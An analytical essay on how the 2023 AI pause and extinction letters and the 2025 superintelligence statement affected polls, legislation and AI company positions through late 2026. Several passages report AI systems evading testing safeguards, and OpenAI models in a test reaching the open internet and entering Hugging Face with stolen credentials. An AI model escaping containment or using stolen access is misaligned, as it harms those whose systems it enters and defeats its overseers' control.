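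Later that April, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral question, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. In the same poll, only 4% chose AI from a list of possible causes of human extinction as the most likely, while 42% chose nuclear war.

On 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement appeared, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults whether they agreed with its full text. An estimated 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. Half of respondents put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. People didn't have to think extinction was likely to agree with the statement, since someone can sensibly want governments to prioritize even a 1% chance of everyone dying.

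| Date (2023) | US adults | What respondents read | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 20,810 | Over 1,000 leaders want a pause, and why | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | about 333 | A pause, with no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April | about 333 | Same wording as on 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April | about 333 | The same, plus the critics' view | 60% | 20% |
| April | 2,444 | Some leaders for a pause, others against | 51% | 25% |
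| 2–3 June | 2,407 | The extinction statement | 59% | 26% |

In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for disagreeing with the extinction statement was that other problems deserved priority. Another reason, given by 23.4%, was that AI would not cause extinction. Some thought AI might become a threat later, and only 8.8% said that people would keep it under control. Those who put other problems first or saw AI as a later threat might change their minds if AI seemed more urgent, and better models could make it seem so as effectively as any statement.

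In all these polls, more people supported the statements than opposed them. But most respondents had only just read the text and had probably not considered the question before. Their answers show how many people would support each statement when asked, not how many the news had persuaded.

### From 5% to 95%

The Future of Life Institute had its own poll ready when it released the superintelligence statement. The poll covered 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The last interviews took place more than two weeks before the statement came out, so the answers were not a response to it.

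The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasised that 64% of respondents thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". The institute described the 5% as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In the press release, Tegmark inverted that figure, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

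The arithmetic is right, but the 95% includes people with very different opinions:

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | about 34% |
| "Ambiguous", in the pollsters' grouping | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

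Tegmark's figure counts everybody outside the 5%, including people who gave no clear view and the 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. AI companies are already racing as part of normal business, so that 11% are arguably content with what is happening now. "They don't want a race" can mean that people oppose a race or only that they have not asked for one. The poll supports Tegmark's figure only in the second sense. The share who oppose a race is 64%, or at most 80% if everyone in the ambiguous group would also object to one.

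Even the 5% depends on the question. Elsewhere in the poll, respondents rated several approaches to AI development separately. Among the 15% of the sample who knew least about AI's current abilities, 39% supported "unrestricted development". Those supporters alone make up about 6% of all adults, more than the 5% who supposedly support the status quo. Some of them presumably also supported regulation when asked about it, since people often agree with whatever a pollster proposes, especially on an unfamiliar subject.

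The 64% is more solid, but respondents read a good deal before answering. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI as exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description added that many AI researchers expected a rapid transition from expert-level AI, perhaps within months or weeks, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents then rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction. This material was reasonably balanced, and an informed answer is useful, but the result reflects what Americans think after a short briefing, which most Americans have not had.

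The question also differed from the statement in that respondents did not have to endorse a prohibition, or the condition that the public must agree before anyone lifts it. And 57% took the same cautious position on expert-level AI, meaning systems that can work independently at the level of skilled professionals. Many of the 64% may therefore have been expressing general unease about powerful AI. If so, they would be less committed to drawing the line at superintelligence, as the institute wanted.

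Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% rejected superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers, which suggests that opposition doesn't come from ignorance. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more enthusiastic, but their self-ratings may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

### Experiments with warnings

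Unlike polls, experiments can separate a warning's effect from that of other news by showing the warning to some people and not others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, quotes these results to support the view in its title.

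These experiments are the best evidence that stories like those about the 2023 statements can change what readers think. They also weaken the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, at least for the general public. Critics such as Sarah Myers West were more worried about regulators' attention, which the experiments did not measure. The experiments also did not test headlines about a list of signatures, and participants answered soon after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

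The Existential Risk Observatory used material much closer to the pause letter. In April 2023 it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items and questioned them before and after. The CNN interview with Russell and the CNBC interview with Marcus, both about the need for a pause, each raised viewers' average estimate of the chance of human extinction by about 9 percentage points. Concern about AI rose by 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN interview and 1.3 after the CNBC interview. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time, which argued for shutting AI down altogether, raised the extinction estimate by 11 percentage points.

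Those effects are large for a few minutes of viewing and are probably overestimates. Only 50 people saw each item, and no control group watched something unrelated. Participants who answer the same questions before and after a video about the dangers of AI can also guess which answers the researcher hopes for. Outside the study, a viewer would have to come across the interview, watch all of it and still care the next week. Even so, the test suggests that a signer explaining himself on television can be persuasive, even if a list of names alone is not.

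Trippenbach and colleagues were more interested in action than belief. They tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people, and those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion about nuclear war. They think it worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

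This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because people can become more concerned about extinction and still do nothing about it. It is bad news for organisers who want voters to pressure politicians, but less so for those who mainly want researchers and officials to feel free to talk.

### Searches, awareness and daily worry

If the statements had changed many minds nationally, longer-running measures should show some trace of it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both 2023 statements, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news reported suicides linked to chatbots. They found "little strong evidence" that the warnings had increased public interest in regulation. Search data usually show interest relative to a peak, so one big spike in 2025 can make earlier ones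 look tiny. A person who heard about the pause letter might also well have searched for "Elon Musk AI letter" instead. But such low search interest would be hard to explain if either statement had started a lasting public debate about regulation.

Public awareness of extinction risk from AI has risen, though the timing doesn't fit the statements very well. In repeated surveys of about 300 Americans, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked respondents to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The extinction statement came out in the year when the figure rose by three points, which is within the margin of error for samples this small. The clearest rise came after April 2024, when the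 two 2023 statements were no longer news and AI had improved a great deal. The post describes its method as rough and the upward trend as more reliable than the 24% figure.

Rethink Priorities happened to measure worry about AI before and after the extinction statement. In April 2023, an estimated 71% of American adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. In early June, a few days after the statement, 68% did. A randomly chosen person from June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from April, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers thought there might have been no real change. If there was one, seven weeks of other AI news could have caused it.

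Even the full three-point change would be compatible with the statement having persuaded some people. If a third of adults had heard about the statement and it caused the entire change, about one in eleven of those who heard about it became noticeably more worried. If everyone had heard about it, the figure would be about one in 33. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, because none of these pollsters reported how many respondents had heard of a statement. The front page and the television interviews show only that a very large number of people had the opportunity to hear about it.

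A pollster could have cheaply measured how many people had heard of the extinction statement by asking about it in June 2023, along with an invented statement to show how many people claim to have heard of anything. The experiments give good reason to think that warnings about extinction can briefly raise concern, but there is no good evidence that any of the three statements changed wider public opinion.

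## What governments, companies and signers did afterwards

The statements could have influenced the few hundred officials and executives who decide how fast AI develops without changing public opinion. If these people learned from the signatures that they would not be acting alone, some of them should have behaved differently afterwards, whereas the signers should have carried on as before if signing was only an easy way to get publicity.

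### When a later event counts as an effect

A strict rule would count a later event as an effect of a statement only if the people involved or their documents cite the statement, the timing fits, and they had not already planned to do the same thing. Without such a rule, a campaigner could plausibly credit a famous statement with almost any of the many things governments and companies have done about AI since 2023.

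A citation is not enough to show that a statement influenced a policy, because officials like to quote well-known texts in support of decisions they have already made. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a statement influenced a policy, and that officials quote such statements in 80% of cases where there was influence and 40% of cases where there wasn't. Finding a quotation then raises the chance of influence only to 33%.

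The rule will also miss some real effects, since a minister may never mention the letter that made her ask for a briefing. A statement may still have contributed to an event that fails the rule, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Official replies to the extinction statement

Rishi Sunak's government was discussing the existential danger of AI before the extinction statement came out. He met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, and Downing Street's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". The Center for AI Safety (2023) cites Sunak's reply to the statement, sent the day after its release, as evidence of the statement's influence. The statement did cause the reply, but in it Sunak also pointed out that he had pressed AI companies about safety the week before.

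When a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the statement, she gave an answer that would have fit almost any question about AI. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said that "we must first mitigate its risks".

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, similar to the one on climate change. The statement may have encouraged that proposal, but it can't have prompted the European Union's main law on AI, which the Commission had drafted two years earlier.

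The summit Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the strongest candidate for a real effect of the statement. He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, and quoted the statement in a speech a week before the meeting. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that he said at the summit that AI might pose "a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". This wording is closer to the headline of the Center's press release than to the sentence people signed. The Center had clearly influenced how a head of government described the problem.

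It is harder to show that the statement caused the summit. Governments rarely agree on such a meeting in eight days, so officials had probably started work before 30 May. The Center also says it was one of the main technical advisers for the summit's scientific programme, so its staff may have influenced the summit more than the signatures did.

The summit produced a declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and an agreement that leading companies would give governments deeper access to their models for testing. Sunak had announced an earlier version of this commitment on access in June. Binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. Most likely, the statement helped put extinction on the agenda of a meeting that Britain would have held in some form anyway.

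### No pause, and a new competitor

The six months that the pause letter asked for would have ended around 22 September 2023. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. At least one company therefore seems to have spent those months training a system more powerful than GPT-4, which the letter had asked all labs not to do.

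Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting an early version of the letter, which had claimed that the training was under way. OpenAI had apparently set its schedule independently, not to comply with the letter.

The pause letter drew one well-documented official response. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI law published an open letter that cited it. They shared some of its concerns, rejected its more alarmist claims and asked for a world summit on AI. Their letter meets all three conditions, although it is not a policy. Sunak's summit resembled the one they requested, but that doesn't show that he was acting on their request.

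Elon Musk was already setting up an AI company when he signed the letter. The Information reported in February 2023 that he was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, became a co-founder of xAI. Musk registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter, and announced it on 12 July, when the proposed pause would still have been in force. xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, on 4 November.

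Musk did not break the letter's literal terms, since xAI described the first Grok as weaker than GPT-4. But the letter also objected to a race between labs, and he was adding a competitor. Speaking about AI more intelligent than people at the Bletchley summit, days before Grok's release, he said it was "not clear to me if we can control such a thing".

Critics can reasonably call this hypocrisy. Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that he thought this was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would act the same way, preferring that everyone stop but refusing to stop alone. Either way, his signature did not predict what he would do if the others kept going.

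Signers who had no company to protect found it easier to act on their concern. Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead the scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to design safer AI. This work took far more effort than signing. But Bengio had changed his mind about AI risk before the first letter, so his later work is better evidence that he was sincere than that the statements influenced him.

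### Bills to ban superintelligence

American lawmakers began using the Future of Life Institute's texts in 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the pause letter's line that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The proposal apparently referred to the superintelligence statement too. This is one of the clearest citations of either text by a legislator, and it came three years after the pause letter. The announcement also quoted recent remarks by Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, so Sanders might have written the same bill without either text.

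Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and presented it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. If so, more than ten months passed before a prominent American politician adopted the statement's main demand.

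Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is considerably stricter than the statement's conditional prohibition. It would permanently ban AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than the statement's. The bill also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

A second part of the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and that the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

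Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill by name, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. They took a larger professional risk than a chief executive did by signing the extinction statement, because they were asking Congress to outlaw something their employers might build. But people who agree about the risk can still disagree about a specific ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes the danger seriously, as preferring "a more measured approach".

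Sanders justified the bill by saying that company leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", and Roll Call did not mention the superintelligence statement. The organisers may have helped less visibly. A week before presenting the bill, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that the Future of Life Institute lists among its projects. Steve Bannon, who had signed the statement, also attended. The institute had evidently kept its unlikely coalition together, which could help a bill more than the original list of names. But Sanders's appearance at the conference doesn't prove that the institute prompted the bill.

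In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). That is about 5% of Parliament's roughly 1,450 members. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach.

Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a broad AI law that same week. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he asked for a single regulator and "proportionate" rules aimed at the greatest risks. Many lawmakers who would never vote for a ban could support those measures. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

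By December 2026 neither country had enacted a ban. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control. The statement had been public for nearly a year before those fears became urgent enough for legislators to act.

### World leaders at the UN

In September 2026 world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in terms that would have been unusual in 2023. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, has 22 signers, including von der Leyen, the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada and Australia. It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set and verify standards.

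Aguirre (2026) counted 22 countries in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but the published list covers 20, because two signers are from Finland and von der Leyen represents the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not on it.

The leaders did not call for a ban or a pause. They mentioned AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. They also mentioned warnings from "leading scientists and executives", but did not name any of the three statements. That reference is too general to count as a citation, but it suggests the leaders thought expert concern would help their case, as the organisers had hoped in 2023.

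The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre. President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' words and asked for enforceable measures, including licensing, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. By then, even the organisers of the superintelligence statement were focusing on a narrower goal.

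The Center for AI Safety was less careful about what leaders had endorsed. *#TeamHuman*, Team Human's 2026 campaign page, claims that "heads of state" are among those calling for no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. The statement's prominent signers include former Irish president Mary Robinson, but the sitting leaders in September asked for testing and oversight.

In November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) took a warmer tone towards the industry, referring to a common responsibility "in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, useful and widely available. Governments were adopting safety as a condition for how more powerful AI is built, while the superintelligence statement made it a condition for starting at all.

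| Event | Cites a statement? | Does the timing fit? | Was it already under way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's reply, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | Talks with companies were | Effect on words |
| Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | Quotes it in full | Yes | The AI law was | Effect on words |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Sunak quoted it beforehand | Yes | Probably, in part | Likely effect on the agenda |
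| Six-month pause, 2023 | – | – | – | Did not happen |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Quotes the pause letter | Three years later | Unknown | Effect on the argument for the bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | None known | Eleven months later | Unknown | Unproven |
| Leaders' call at the UN, September 2026 | Only "scientists and executives" | Eleven months later | Unknown | Unproven |

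### How company leaders came to talk about pacing

Altman's critics could say that he refused to sign a call for a pause in 2023 and then asked for something similar in 2026. That July he told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AI companies might need to control the pace of development so that society had time to adapt. He added that they would have to avoid appearing to capture their regulators or collude. 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, calls this a reversal.

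The reversal was smaller than it looks, because OpenAI held essentially the same position in 2026 as in 2023 and still put the need for action in the future. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, OpenAI wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The pause letter quoted that passage and replied that the time had come. In July 2026, when "Pacing the Frontier" came out, OpenAI said that AI might someday speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace.

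Anthropic went a little further, saying that its research on recursive self-improvement showed a need for tools to regulate the pace deliberately so that society could prepare. In July, neither company promised to slow down.

| Date | Company leader or company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI | Developers may at some point need to limit growth |
| May 2023 | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Extinction risk should be a global priority |
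| December 2025 | Musk | Would slow AI down if he could |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Would support a pause if others paused too |
| February 2026 | Amodei | In favour of trying, if other countries also slowed |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The world needs tools to control the pace |
| September 2026 | Amodei, then Altman and Musk | The industry needs to slow down |

The clearest change came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay saying that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

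Amodei also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman soon made a similar promise, referring to Amodei by name. Unless OpenAI had already planned the change, the link between Amodei's essay and Altman's promise is better documented than any link between the extinction statement and a company's actions. It also shows how coordination might work in practice, with one company taking a specific, visible step and a rival matching it.

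OpenAI had taken a small step on its own in August, when it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It released Astra on 3 September. Berkowitz noted that it is hard to imagine companies restraining themselves when so much money is at stake. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop freely available models and concentrate power in Anthropic. A company near the front has reason to favour a slowdown that preserves its lead, but that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, who run competitors of Anthropic, agreed.

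### Better models as the cause

Company leaders mostly explain the change by pointing to what AI can now do. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay, he complained that much of the talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 had been exaggerated and had sounded like religion or science fiction, though he had signed the extinction statement during that period.

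Later that year, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic referred to automated AI research in July. In September, Amodei cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that OpenAI's models had reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw and had entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

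The timing fits this explanation too. Altman sounded more optimistic in the two years after the 2023 statements, and leaders began talking about slowing down only as AI took over more of the work of building AI. If the statements had changed the companies' conduct, the change should have come in 2023 or soon after. The July break-in can't have started the talk of slowing down, because Hassabis and Amodei had already said they would accept a slowdown if others joined. But it may explain why Altman stopped describing the need to slow down as a possibility. Between July and September there was also a public resignation at Anthropic and what Berkowitz called a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage".

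The letters may have shaped how people responded. The July petition used the word "pacing", and within two months Amodei, Altman and Guterres were all using it. A shared term that does not mean "pause" may have made it easier for rivals to agree in public. However, Altman had said that OpenAI helped with the petition's language, so his later use of the word is not evidence that the petition persuaded him.

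If better models were the main cause, companies that signed nothing should have moved in the same direction as companies whose leaders signed. Musk does not appear on the extinction list, and his company was missing from "Pacing the Frontier", yet he endorsed Amodei's call within hours. One case can't settle the question, especially as Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, but it fits better with improved models being the cause than with signing being the cause.

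### The Future of Life Institute's case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the institute promoted a new signed statement against that company alone. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reported that the signers wanted to "curb Anthropic's political influence". The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Babuschkin, as well as the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.

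Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of having "two faces", because they warned the public that self-improving AI could become uncontrollable but told investors that it gave the company a competitive advantage. The institute pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic had promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and that its model Claude now wrote over 90% of the company's code. Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress caused by AI. According to the institute, Anthropic had also, earlier in 2026, dropped its promise to pause unsafe development.

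Anthropic says the world should slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law requiring tests of the most advanced models and letting the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted to stop sales of the best chips to China. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to lead.

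The institute and Anthropic therefore agree that governments should be able to stop dangerous models, but they disagree about what a company should do before governments act. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improvement immediately and lobby for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Anthropic would reply that if it stopped first, developers who take fewer precautions would take the lead. That reply would be more convincing if Anthropic had kept some binding limit on its own conduct. Its promise to give outside evaluators access is useful but isn't such a limit.

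The filing is better evidence for Tegmark's charge than Anthropic's old sales pitch, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a filing. But it also shows that Anthropic told investors about the same acceleration it had warned the public about, so its messages to the two audiences seem less different than Tegmark suggests.

Amodei could sign both the extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier" and keep accelerating without breaking his word, because neither included a call for companies to slow down. His September essay is harder to reconcile with the filing. He wrote that "we must slow the pace", and Anthropic then told investors that its progress might be about to speed up dramatically.
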